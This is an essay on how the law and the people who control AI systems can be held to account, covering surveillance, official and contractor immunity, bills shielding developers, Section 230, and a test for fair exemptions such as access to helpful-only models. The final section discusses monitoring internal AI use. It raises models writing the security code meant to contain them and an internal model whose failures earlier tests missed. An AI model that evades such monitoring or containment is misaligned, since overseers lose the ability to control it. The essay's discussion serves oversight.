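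This kind of surveillance was feasible before modern AI, but it took many analysts to make sense of the data. A language model can read a million people's records and summarize each person's. Amodei was referring to this change when he said that the law was not written for such surveillance. Because of it, a promise to obey the law protects people less than it did when the law was written.

Government lawyers have also stretched statutes. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a law that allowed it to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Its lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because the useful ones were somewhere among them. A court that met in secret accepted this. In 2015 an ordinary federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme. During those nine years, a rule limiting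 an AI model to "lawful use" would have let the agency search the records with it.

Agency lawyers do sometimes refuse to approve what the government wants to do. In 2004 senior Justice Department lawyers would not certify that part of a secret surveillance programme was legal. Several officials prepared to resign, and President Bush changed the programme. The law was effective because the lawyers were willing to say no to a president who could not easily do without them. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders. Their successors may be just as independent, but they know their predecessors were dismissed.

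Forethought also points out that soldiers and civil servants can refuse or delay an illegal order. It cites South Korean commanders who refused orders when the president declared martial law in 2024. If AI does the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader no longer needs their agreement. Training government models to follow the law might replace some of this check, but somebody would still have to decide whose interpretation of the law the models learned.

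The Anthropic case shows how outside review of an agency's view of the law can work. Hegseth announced a boycott of Anthropic by every military contractor, and Judge Lin held that no statute gave him that power. His department admitted that it had also skipped some of the steps the law required. A judge stopped him from enforcing the boycott within a month of his announcement.

Unlike the marchers, Anthropic could afford excellent lawyers and knew what the government had done to it, because Hegseth had posted it on social media. If an agency bought records of a marcher's movements, the marcher would probably never find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had listened to them. Even if a marcher had proof, the officials responsible might be immune from his suit.

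## Do legal immunities shield developers and officials?

Suppose the marcher does learn that a federal agency bought and searched records of his movements, and he sues. He could still get nothing from the officials responsible, for four different reasons that people often lump together as "immunity".

The officials may have had *no duty* towards him. If no law forbade the agency from buying phone locations, he has no grounds to sue. If a law did forbid it, the officials may have an *immunity*, which prevents him from holding them to that law in court. If they had a duty and no immunity, he may still have *no practical remedy*, perhaps because the evidence is secret or because a lawyer would cost more than he could win. And if he wins damages, *someone else may pay* them, usually the officials' employer.

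Abolishing immunity would help only a marcher who had a legal claim and could prove it. Someone harmed by conduct that no law forbids needs a new law.

Lawyers also distinguish between an *immunity from suit* and a *defence to liability*. Either can defeat a claim, but an immunity from suit also entitles the defendant to avoid the trial itself. If the judge rejects the immunity, the defendant can usually appeal at once, and the case may stop during the appeal. A defendant who has only a defence normally has to wait until the case is over to appeal. In the meantime, the other side can demand her emails and question her under oath, which may be the only way to learn what an agency or a company did with a model.

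### Officials who rely on AI

*Sovereign immunity* means that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has consented to many kinds of lawsuit. People can ask a court to overturn a federal agency's unlawful decision, though they can't get damages that way. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets them claim damages for the carelessness of federal employees, but not for decisions that involve policy judgment.

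Suppose a doctor at a veterans' hospital trusts an AI system that misses a tumour on a scan. The patient can sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act if the doctor was careless to trust it. Suing over the decision to buy a cheap system would be much harder, because weighing cost against accuracy is a policy judgment. If everyone took proper care and the software was still wrong, the patient probably has no claim, because the Act covers wrongful acts by employees, not errors by software.

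*Qualified immunity* protects individual officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" when they acted. To decide whether it was, judges often look for an earlier decision with very similar facts. In 1970 Attorney General John Mitchell authorised a wiretap on a radical group without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that such wiretaps require a warrant. In 1985 it held that Mitchell did not have to pay damages to a man whose calls the government had overheard, because the law had been unclear in 1970.

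Officials who use AI in new ways will often be able to claim immunity as Mitchell did, because no court has yet considered most of what an agency could do with a language model and a million people's records. Since 2009, judges have also been able to grant immunity without deciding whether the official broke the law, so the next official who does the same thing can again say the law is unclear.

But using AI does not always raise a new legal question. Police have long needed good grounds to arrest anyone, so an officer who arrests a man only because software matched his face to a blurry photograph gains little by arguing that the technology is new. In 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after such a match. The city settled his suit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based only on a face match.

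The city paid, as employers nearly always do. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, studied civil rights suits against dozens of American police departments and found that officers personally paid about 0.02 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered. This weakens both the usual argument that officers need immunity to save them from financial ruin and the hope that abolishing immunity would, by itself, make them more careful.

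Suing a federal official is harder still. An 1871 statute lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate the Constitution, but no general statute allows such claims against federal officials. The Supreme Court once allowed some of these claims without a statute, but since 1980 it has refused every new kind it has considered. If the agents who searched the marcher's movements violated only the Constitution, he probably can't get damages from them even if they have no immunity.

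### The president

A president has much more protection than other officials. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that nobody can sue a president for damages over his official acts, even after he leaves office. In *Trump v. United States* (2024) it added immunity from criminal prosecution, by six votes to three. The immunity is absolute when a president uses powers that belong to him alone, such as pardoning. For other official acts he is at least presumptively immune, and to overcome that presumption prosecutors have to show that the charge would not intrude on the work of the executive branch. He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

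Suppose a president tells the Justice Department to have an AI system search for a crime to charge each marcher with. The majority treated directing investigations and prosecutions as a power that belongs only to the president, and courts may not consider his motives when deciding whether an act is official. He would have absolute immunity even if he only wanted to punish his critics. If he told an intelligence agency to read the marchers' email, he would probably be presumptively immune. If he used campaign money to hire a hacker to do it, he would probably have no immunity.

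The 2024 ruling protects only the president. Staff who carry out his criminal orders can still go to prison, which gives them a reason to refuse, although he can pardon them for federal crimes. AI might weaken this check by letting a president rely on one willing engineer instead of fifty analysts, so that he would have to promise only one pardon.

### Contractors

A company that sells AI to the government does not acquire the government's immunity, but it may have a narrower defence. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier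 warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

An AI developer would struggle to meet the requirement of precise specifications, because nobody can specify in advance everything a model will do. If the Pentagon asked only for software that identifies vehicles accurately, the developer made the design choices and should answer for them. But if officials told the developer to remove the step where a soldier confirms each target, and the developer warned them how often the model was wrong, the defence would be strong. The duty to warn at least gives developers a reason to pass on bad test results. When the defence succeeds, a soldier's family may have nobody to sue, because soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries in service.

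Contractors that provide services rely on a different defence. The Supreme Court held in *Yearsley* (1940) that contractors are not liable for acts they carry out under authority the government has validly given them, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* explains. They lose this protection if they go beyond their instructions. The Navy hired the advertising agency Campbell-Ewald to send recruiting texts to young people who had agreed to receive them, but the texts also reached people who had not agreed, including José Gomez, who was about 40. The Court held in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) that a contractor has no immunity when it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

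The Court went further in February 2026, in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. Detainees at an immigration detention centre that GEO runs in Colorado sued over work they did for a dollar a day or less. GEO said the government had authorised and directed its policies. The trial judge found that the immigration agency had not explicitly required them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*. GEO wanted to appeal immediately, but the justices held that it could not, because *Yearsley* provides only a defence to liability. They reasoned partly that true sovereign immunity protects even unlawful conduct, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That Federal Contractors Cannot Immediately Appeal* (2026). FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* points out that the federal government itself sided with the detainees.

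After *GEO*, a company that scans a march for an agency can't use an early appeal to delay handing over its records. If the agency asked only for the organisers' names and the company chose to get them by breaking into phones, the company would probably also lose the case.

### Bills to shield developers

No American statute gives AI developers general immunity, though legislators have proposed several partial immunities. The broadest was in Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would not be liable for *critical harms*, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful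 human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill would have shielded a developer only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and thresholds, but the bill set no minimum standard for them, so a developer could have qualified by following a weak protocol. A court might have found a developer reckless for knowingly adopting a weak protocol, but the victims would have had to prove recklessness.

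The shield also had a strange lower limit of 100 victims. If a developer's carelessness helped someone poison 99 people, all of them could sue the developer, but if it helped poison 100, none of them could win by proving carelessness.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444 and that Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic overstated the immunity, since reckless developers would have remained liable, as would those whose models did less damage than the bill covered. The bill missed its deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that in July the governor instead signed SB 315, which requires independent safety audits. Only state officials can enforce that law, so victims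 can't sue under it.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. A developer would have to publish the model's specifications, and the professional would keep the legal duty to check its answers. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, Lummis denies that this is blanket immunity. If a doctor carelessly accepts a wrong dose from the system, the patient can still sue the doctor. But if the error would have fooled any competent doctor, the doctor was not careless and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss.

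Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced that September, would lift legal duties rather than block lawsuits. AI companies could ask a White House office to waive federal rules for up to two years at a time, and for up to ten years in total. They would have to explain the risks in advance and report any harm within 72 hours, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. Cruz calls the sandbox "not a free pass". An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects that a waiver would take effect automatically if the responsible agency did not act within 90 days, and that the White House could overrule an agency that refused. The RISE and SANDBOX bills both stalled in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

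Developers have also sought *pre-emption*, by which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But Congress has not passed a statute that overrides them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes.

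The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, and would impose federal ones instead. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so a victim could presumably still sue a careless developer for negligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, but that Obernolte has not agreed.

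The July text of Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give licensed auditors sweeping immunity from suit if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by an auditor's wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, because auditors who feared bankruptcy might refuse the work. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to risk displeasing a client.

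### Is a developer liable for what its model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. If someone falsely writes on Facebook that a teacher has a criminal record, the teacher can sue the writer but not Facebook. The protection covers only information from "another information content provider", a term that includes anyone responsible even in part for creating the content. If a chatbot makes up the same claim, nobody else wrote it, so the chatbot's developer may not be protected.

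*Reason* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, says it will be no defence when ChatGPT creates the content. The lawyer Jess Miers disagrees in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, arguing that the output depends entirely on what users ask. Her argument is convincing if a user tells the chatbot to write something false about a teacher, but not if a parent merely asks who the teacher is. A developer would have a better argument when its model repeats a sentence from someone else's web page. *Reason* also quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who warns that immunity for false output would leave the victim with no recourse "against anyone".

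Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects AI developers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI continue without deciding whether the law applied. The same year a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case decided under ordinary defamation law, according to Quinn Emanuel, so developers can win without special immunity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework", Semafor reports.

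Even if Section 230 covers a model's output, it provides only a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. The Ninth Circuit held this in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), when it dismissed Meta's early appeal in litigation over whether its platforms addict children. A judge can still throw out a claim at the start, but a company that loses at that stage normally has to continue with the case.

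### One break-in, four defendants

Suppose someone without a warrant tells an AI agent to break into a march organiser's email account and copy her messages. The federal Stored Communications Act makes this a crime and lets her sue. Because the person ordered the break-in, nobody can call it an accident, whereas OpenAI could say that of what its agents did in 2026.

| Who gave the order | Whom she can sue | Main defence | Who probably pays |
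|---|---|---|---|
| A private user | The user | None that depends on who he is | The user, if he has the money |
| A developer's employee | The employee, and the company if this was part of her work | The company may say that she acted for herself | The company if she acted for it, otherwise the employee |
| A federal contractor | The contractor | The government validly authorised and directed the break-in | The contractor, unless the government agreed to cover it |
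| A federal official | The official, and the United States if the violation was wilful | Qualified immunity for the official, if courts allow it and the law was unclear | The government |

Private users have the least legal protection, but they may be the worst people to sue because they may have no money. An executive who acted against a neighbour she disliked would be liable alone, but if she was gathering information on one of the company's critics, the company would probably have to pay too. California requires employers to cover employees' losses from obeying unlawful orders, unless the employees believed at the time that the orders were unlawful.

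The contractor's defence should fail, since an agency that has no warrant can't validly authorise the break-in. But Congress can grant a contractor immunity afterwards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, telephone companies helped the government listen to calls without warrants, and their customers sued. In 2008 Congress told judges to dismiss these suits if the attorney general certified that the companies had the government's written assurance that the programme was lawful. A judge dismissed dozens of them the next year. Unlike an ordinary user, an AI company that helps with secret surveillance could hope for the same treatment.

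Qualified immunity probably wouldn't protect the official either, because courts have made it fairly clear that the government needs a warrant to read someone's email. The immunity would matter more if she had used a new technique that no court had considered. If a court then decided that the Act forbade the technique, a private user who had tried it would still owe damages, while the official might owe nothing because the law had been unclear.

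All four could face prosecution, since qualified immunity does not apply to criminal charges and Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law. But the Justice Department would have to bring the charges, and it may not want to prosecute an official who was following the administration's orders.

The organiser could also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. Immunity from damages usually doesn't prevent one. Judges are very reluctant to issue orders to a president, but they can issue them to the officials who carry out his instructions. Anthropic got its first relief against the Pentagon this way. An injunction is less useful to someone whose injury is over. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused one to Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police had choked until he passed out, because he could not show that they were likely to do it to him again. The organiser would have the same difficulty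 if the official had read her email once and then stopped.

### Is immunity worth what it costs the injured?

The best argument for protecting officials is that immunity lets them use their own judgment. Suppose a social worker has to decide whether to take a child from his parents, and an AI system has rated the danger as high. She has met the family and thinks the system is wrong. If she could be sued personally for a mistake, she might follow the rating every time, because that would be easier to defend in court. Immunity makes it safer for her to disagree with the system. But it also protects a colleague who never questions the rating, so their employer should have to pay for careless decisions even if the social workers do not.

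Developers argue that liability slows innovation and that a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry group, also says that differing state rules burden small businesses most, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules but a weak one for SB 3444, which protected only developers of models so expensive that few small businesses could train one. The group's economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

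Immunity shifts the cost of harm away from the developer without reducing the harm. If a careless release helped someone poison 200 people, the survivors would still have hospital bills, and under SB 3444 they would have had to pay those bills themselves or find someone other than the developer to pay them.

Congress has sometimes limited an industry's liability and still provided for the people it injures. Since the 1980s, American vaccine makers have had broad protection from suits, but a tax on each dose pays for a fund that compensates people harmed by vaccines. Nuclear reactor operators have capped liability, and in return they must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. An AI developer could accept a similar bargain, which would remove the risk of bankruptcy and let victims get their bills paid without proving recklessness. SB 3444 offered developers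 the protection without requiring insurance or a fund.

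## Which exemptions are compatible with equal standing?

A fire chief who closes a burning street is exempt from her own order because she has to enter the street to do her job. Kolodny ranks equal application last among the secondary factors, apparently because of offices like hers. As Valliere reports his view, other tempering factors can still make an exempt official's power acceptable. The residents can accept the chief's exemption because it ends when the fire does and the town can dismiss her.

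Valliere doubts that any task is too complicated to manage without a centralised hierarchy. Even if some tasks are, he thinks it too risky to exempt the people in charge, because they can use the advantages of office, especially information, to strengthen their hold on it. That brings them more information, and eventually they form something like a caste. He adds that government officials often escape the standards they enforce, and that capitalist businesses would probably collapse if they had to practise equal application internally. Kolodny responds to such facts by not insisting on equal application, whereas Valliere would rather give up the large hierarchies.

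Kolodny is right that some exemptions are unavoidable. Even in the decentralised society that Valliere hopes for, whoever fights the fire has to cross the line that keeps everyone else back. Neighbours could take turns, which would stop any of them from settling into the role, but the one on duty would still be exempt. Kolodny's reason doesn't support his ranking, though, because a requirement that some offices can't meet may still matter a great deal everywhere else. Doctors, for example, may break a confidence to prevent a murder, but confidentiality is still among their most important duties.

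Valliere gives little evidence of how often exempt officials entrench themselves, and this must depend on what the exemption gives them. A fire chief who is allowed into a closed street learns nothing there that would help her keep her job. An executive with sole use of her company's best model could use it to study her rivals, draft her case to the board and predict which regulators will object. The exemption itself would give her the information and skill that Valliere worries about, so his warning applies better to AI controllers than to most officials.

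### Gowder's three principles

The three principles of the rule of law that Paul Gowder proposes in *The Rule of Law and Equality* help to distinguish the fire chief from the executive. *Regularity* means that officials use the state's force only when a reasonable, good-faith reading of existing, reasonably specific rules authorises it. *Publicity* means that people can find out those rules, that officials explain how they applied them, and that anyone they coerce has a chance to argue back. *Generality* means that neither the rules nor officials' discretion draw irrelevant distinctions between people. Regularity and publicity make ordinary people more nearly equal to officials, and generality makes them more nearly equal to one another.

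Regularity can allow discretion. Gowder accepts that a government may use a standard as vague as "public purpose" to force someone to sell a house to make way for a road, because the process is slow and independent judges review it. By contrast, police who could arrest anyone "whenever it is just" could frighten whomever they liked. In his view, the less the written rules constrain an official, the more other checks are needed.

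Gowder's later chapter, *The strong version of the rule of law*, argues that generality can't mean treating everyone identically, which would forbid nearly every exemption, and that nobody can tell whether a law is general just by reading it. A rule that reserves two parking spaces for disabled people and a rule that bans black people from riding motorbikes in the park both single out a group, but only the second is objectionable. Forbidding laws that name individuals doesn't help, because a legislature can describe a man by his address. Hayek's idea that lawmakers should not know whom their law will affect doesn't help either, because legislators who conscript all redheads know which group they are targeting even if they don't know anyone's name.

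Gowder proposes that a distinction is relevant if *public reasons* can justify it to everyone concerned, meaning reasons that one can reasonably expect other people to accept as free and equal citizens. A driver who can't use an empty disabled space in a full car park is inconvenienced, but he can see why the space is reserved without thinking any less of himself. If the space were reserved for the mayor's friends, he could accept it only by agreeing that they mattered more than he did.

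Gowder judges what people can reasonably accept by their community's understanding of what it means to treat someone as an equal. Relying on the rule-maker's own opinion would make the test too easy to satisfy, and requiring the losers to agree would give each of them a veto. He then asks whether a suitable reason for the law exists, whether or not any legislator had it in mind.

That seems too generous for exemptions, since a company can nearly always think of a safety reason afterwards. Gowder's *Equal Law in an Unequal World* (2014) is stricter about pretexts. France banned religious symbols in its state schools in 2004, and he dismisses the official reason, secularism, as a sham because of the hostility Muslims faced there at the time. Many French people would dispute this, but comparing what an exemption covers with the reason given for it is still sensible. If a company says it keeps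 a helpful-only model for safety testing, and the sales director has a login, safety testing does not explain his access.

Gowder applies his principles only to states, which claim that people are obliged to submit to their force and which leave them nobody else to turn to. An AI company that exempts its executives therefore doesn't violate the rule of law as he defines it. But one of his examples of how superiors treat inferiors is a boss who needs no particular reason to fire an employee, so he evidently thinks private power can be similarly insulting. Applying his principles to companies goes further than he does, and it works better for his concern about insult than for his concern about fear, because a company can't send anyone to prison.

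### A test for exemptions

Neither Kolodny, Valliere nor Gowder offers a test for deciding which exemptions are compatible with equal standing. The following one is a synthesis of their ideas:

1. Does the office need the exemption?
2. Is the exemption public?
3. Is it limited to that need?
4. Who grants it?
5. What replaces the missing rule?

The standard of need comes from Kolodny, and it is high. According to Valliere, Kolodny holds that the impersonal reasons for an office fully justify it only if the office serves those reasons better than any alternative without a similar inequality. Valliere calls this a "fairly explosive stipulation" and complains that Kolodny never returns to it. By this standard, an exemption must let the office do its work better than it could under the ordinary rule, and convenience alone does not justify one.

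Publicity matters because a secret exemption is insulting even if it does no harm. Under what the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen calls *acoustic separation*, a state announces strict criminal laws while its judges quietly follow more lenient ones. People might behave better as a result, but Gowder objects that officials would be treating them as children who can't be trusted with the real rules. A company that bans profiling but keeps an unpublished list of staff who may do it treats its users in much the same way.

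The limit comes from Kolodny's secondary factor, which is that officials use no more discretion than their office requires. Valliere thinks this is hard to maintain, because organisations expand their missions and people get used to their privileges. He also distrusts Kolodny's separation of the office from the person who holds it, since people carry habits learned in an office into their private lives. An engineer who has worked for a year with a model that never refuses may start using it privately, first to plan his holidays and then to look up his sister's new boyfriend.

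Asking who grants the exemption applies Locke's principle that nobody should judge his own case. The question about a replacement follows from Gowder's view that something else must constrain officials where the rules do not. The fire chief does well on all five questions. She needs to enter the street, everyone can see her do it, she has to leave when the fire is out, the town gave her the power, and she must answer for anything that goes missing from the houses.

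An exemption the office doesn't need is incompatible with equal standing, however good the answers to the other questions are. Announcing an unnecessary privilege, for example, only shows everyone else that they have lower standing. The remaining questions are more a matter of degree, and a good answer to one can partly make up for a poor answer to another.

### Four exemptions

A safety tester needs a helpful-only model, one that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals would spoil the tests. The company can say publicly that it keeps such a model, how many people use it and what for, without publishing what they learn. It can limit each tester to particular tests and close the account when they end. The main weakness is that the company itself grants the access. It can partly make up for this by recording everything the tester types and having someone outside the team, or preferably outside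 the company, read the records. Users whose requests the public model refuses have a reason to accept this exemption, because the testing protects them too.

An executive wants to use a helpful-only model to plan a takeover because it never objects, which makes it quicker. But the public model can compare prices and draft an offer, and if it refuses to dig up private details about the other firm's directors, it is doing what the company designed it to do. If her plans are too confidential for a public product, the company can run the ordinary model on a private computer with its refusals intact. If the model refuses harmless questions about redundancies, her customers have the same problem, and the company should fix it for everyone. The exemption fails because she doesn't need it. She would also probably be granting it to herself, and the only reason she could offer her users is that it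 helps the company to win.

An intelligence agency may need an exemption from a surveillance limit that other users of AI must follow, because it sometimes has to read a suspect's messages without telling him. This conflicts with publicity, since he can't argue against a search he doesn't know about. But the agency can keep the search secret while a public statute specifies whom it may search, on what grounds, and who must approve it. If the agency's lawyers have a secret interpretation of the statute, the public doesn't know the real rule, and the exemption isn't compatible with equal standing.

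Gowder points out that secrecy also gives people reason to fear an officer who follows the rules, because they can't find out what the rules are. Someone who wants to join a protest march but can't tell whether marching is a ground for a search may stay home, even if the agency would never have searched him.

Neither an agency's own lawyers nor the executives of the company that supplies the model should grant the exemption, so neither side of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had a fully satisfactory answer. A legislature can set the terms, and a judge can approve particular searches. To make up for the rule it is exempt from, the agency could be required to tell people afterwards. German law generally requires this after individual surveillance, once telling the person would no longer endanger the surveillance's purpose. Under these conditions the exemption can be compatible with equal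 standing, but a general permission to do whatever the agency considers lawful can't, because it isn't limited to any need.

Suppose a developer lets a large software company use a stronger cyber model than the public can, such as Mythos Preview, to repair flaws before attackers find them. The company clearly needs it. The developer can publish the list of recipients and how it chose them, limit the model to defensive work, and end the special access once the repairs are released.

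A list of exempt firms can be fair if the developer can justify it to the firms left off. A smaller competitor could accept the reason "They maintain software that you rely on", even though it loses by the exemption, but not "They are our biggest customer". The first reason also covers a volunteer whose program is equally important, so the developer should let anyone who meets the criteria apply, and someone outside its sales staff should decide. Those exempted from the model's ordinary refusals could instead be required to share their repairs promptly and report how they used the model.

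A difficulty in all four cases is that the people who want an exemption usually know most about whether they need it. The tester's manager can describe the tests in detail, while a user can only guess. Whoever grants an exemption therefore has reason to demand evidence and set an end date. Gowder notes that a law can be general at one time and not at another, because the facts that justified it may change. A cyber model that was dangerous in April may be weaker by December than models anyone can download, and it would then be harmless to give everyone the access that only the firm had.

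### The same rule for everyone

Removing every exemption would not guarantee fairness, because a rule can apply to everyone and burden only some of them. Suppose a developer rewrites its clause on competing models so that nobody, including its own executives, may use its model to build a rival to the company. The executives could easily comply, because the company would own their next model, so it would not be a rival. But a start-up that wanted to train a better chatbot would have to do so without using the developer's model.

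In his novel *The Red Lily* (1894), Anatole France mocked "the majestic equality of the laws", which forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, beg or steal bread. In a 1950 paper quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3991* (2022), Hayek called France's line a cliché and complained that progressives had been attacking "merely formal" equality before the law for fifty or sixty years.

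Hayek had a reason to be protective of equality under the law: a police officer who may exempt certain people from a law can just as easily single them out for enforcement. Gowder sides with Anatole France but still defends equality under the law. He thinks that a rule worded identically for everyone can fail to be general because of the conditions in which people live.

Gowder's main example is the literacy test that southern states used after the American Civil War to decide who could vote. Even an honestly run test, with the same questions for everyone, would have wronged the freed slaves, because the society that now demanded literacy had denied them an education. The state could have put this right either by abolishing the test or by giving them a decent education first. Gowder reasons the same way about theft. If a state leaves people so poor that they have no choice but to steal food,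 it must either repeal its laws against theft or end that degree of poverty. It can't reasonably repeal the laws, so it must end the poverty. He admits this assumes that society is responsible for extreme poverty and able to relieve it.

The start-up is far better off than a man who has to sleep under a bridge. It can collect its own training data, at greater expense, and nobody makes it an offender just for existing. An unequal burden can also be fair, as with a ban on hacking, which doesn't burden honest people. But the developer can't defend its clause by saying that it obeys the clause too. It needs a reason that the start-up could accept, such as needing to earn back the cost of training. Patent law stops rivals from copying an invention for a similar reason, but a patent expires and the inventor has to publish how the invention works.

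Here too, the developer could choose between Gowder's remedies. It could change the rule, for example by letting the ban on a model's outputs lapse after two years, or change the conditions by selling licences at a price a small company can afford. Making its executives promise to obey the clause would achieve nothing.

Lawmakers can make the same mistake. If a country banned the training of models above a certain size from next January, the ban would cover every company equally, but companies that had already trained such models would keep their models and might even lobby for the ban.

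### The power to write the rule

Suppose the executive has given up her helpful-only model, no unpublished list exists, and the company's rules burden her as much as they burden anyone else. She still decides what the rules say, which gives her a power over her users that they don't have over her.

*Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a philosophical paper on equality before the law, distinguishes equality in the content of the law from equality in how courts and police apply it, which people often confuse. South Africa's apartheid laws violated equality in content by writing racial distinctions into the statutes. A prejudiced judge can violate equality in application even if the statutes are fair. The jurist Hans Kelsen thought that equal application had hardly anything to do with equality, because it required only that courts draw no distinctions that the law itself did not draw, and they could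 do that with an unjust law as well as a just one.

Kelsen goes too far, because a poor man whose judge applies the law as written is better off than one whose judge favours the rich. But he shows how little equal application can achieve when the same person writes the rule and follows it. An executive who writes "except senior staff" into a usage policy, and then applies it to the letter, has applied it equally in Kelsen's sense. Gowder's principle of generality would rule out the exception, but even his principles leave her free to choose among rules that make no unfair distinctions. They constrain legislation only indirectly, by requiring that officials have suitable laws to enforce. Under them, a legislature doesn't have to give reasons for an ordinary statute, and regularity and publicity, the weaker part of his theory, can hold in a state that isn't a democracy. Similarly, a company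 could have clear, published and impartial rules while its users had no say in them.

She also decides what the rules mean. OpenAI, for example, bans academic dishonesty, and the company decides whether a student who asks for an essay outline has broken that rule. An executive at the company who is taking an evening class is under the same ban, but if she interprets it, she will never unexpectedly be found to have broken it.

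Someone who controls an AI company can also change its rules when it suits her. If she finishes compiling a file on her neighbour on Tuesday and bans profiling on Wednesday, she has obeyed her company's policy on both days. A user who planned to start a similar file on Thursday has to go without one to obey the same policy.

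## How could the people who control AI be bound in practice?

An executive can change her company's rule on profiling overnight if nobody else has to agree. Most safeguards against AI controllers have the same weakness. People who can amend a policy can also waive it, and those who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. A safeguard's value therefore depends partly on who could switch it off and who would notice.

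### Rules for staff and records of what they do

The easiest safeguard would be to state in the usage policy that it covers the company's own employees and executives on every model, released or not. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies write usage policies for internal models, give staff different levels of access, and set up two bodies to oversee internal use. A company could enforce such a policy by dismissing an engineer who broke it, but only the board could dismiss the chief executive.

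Someone also has to decide what the policy means. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, wrote that the company's usage policy "can be read in a few ways", according to Platformer's *What is OpenAI going to do when the truth comes out?*. She was discussing software that lets people control drones by voice. The software helps to build a weapon if it and the drone count as one system, but perhaps not if they count separately. An executive who interprets the policy in her own case can choose whichever reading suits her, so someone who doesn't report to her should interpret it.

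A policy for staff also achieves little if nobody can see what they do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed AI companies' public statements for *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) and concluded that the companies did not monitor most internal use. He wants them, at a minimum, to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs, and follow up on anything worrying. As models improve, he thinks companies will also need systems that can step in while a model is working.

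Adler worries mainly about the models, which may be writing the security code meant to contain them. He thinks AI companies are more like laboratories that test new pathogens than like carmakers, which can test a prototype on their own grounds without endangering pedestrians. The logs he wants would also show whether an executive had asked for a file on her neighbour.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described some monitoring since then. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027, meaning central records of all its critical AI development. An AI system would search these records for worrying behaviour by people as well as models. But the records might not include an executive's questions about her neighbour, which might not count as AI development. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company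 withdrew an internal model whose failures earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding monitoring that covers the whole of a long task.

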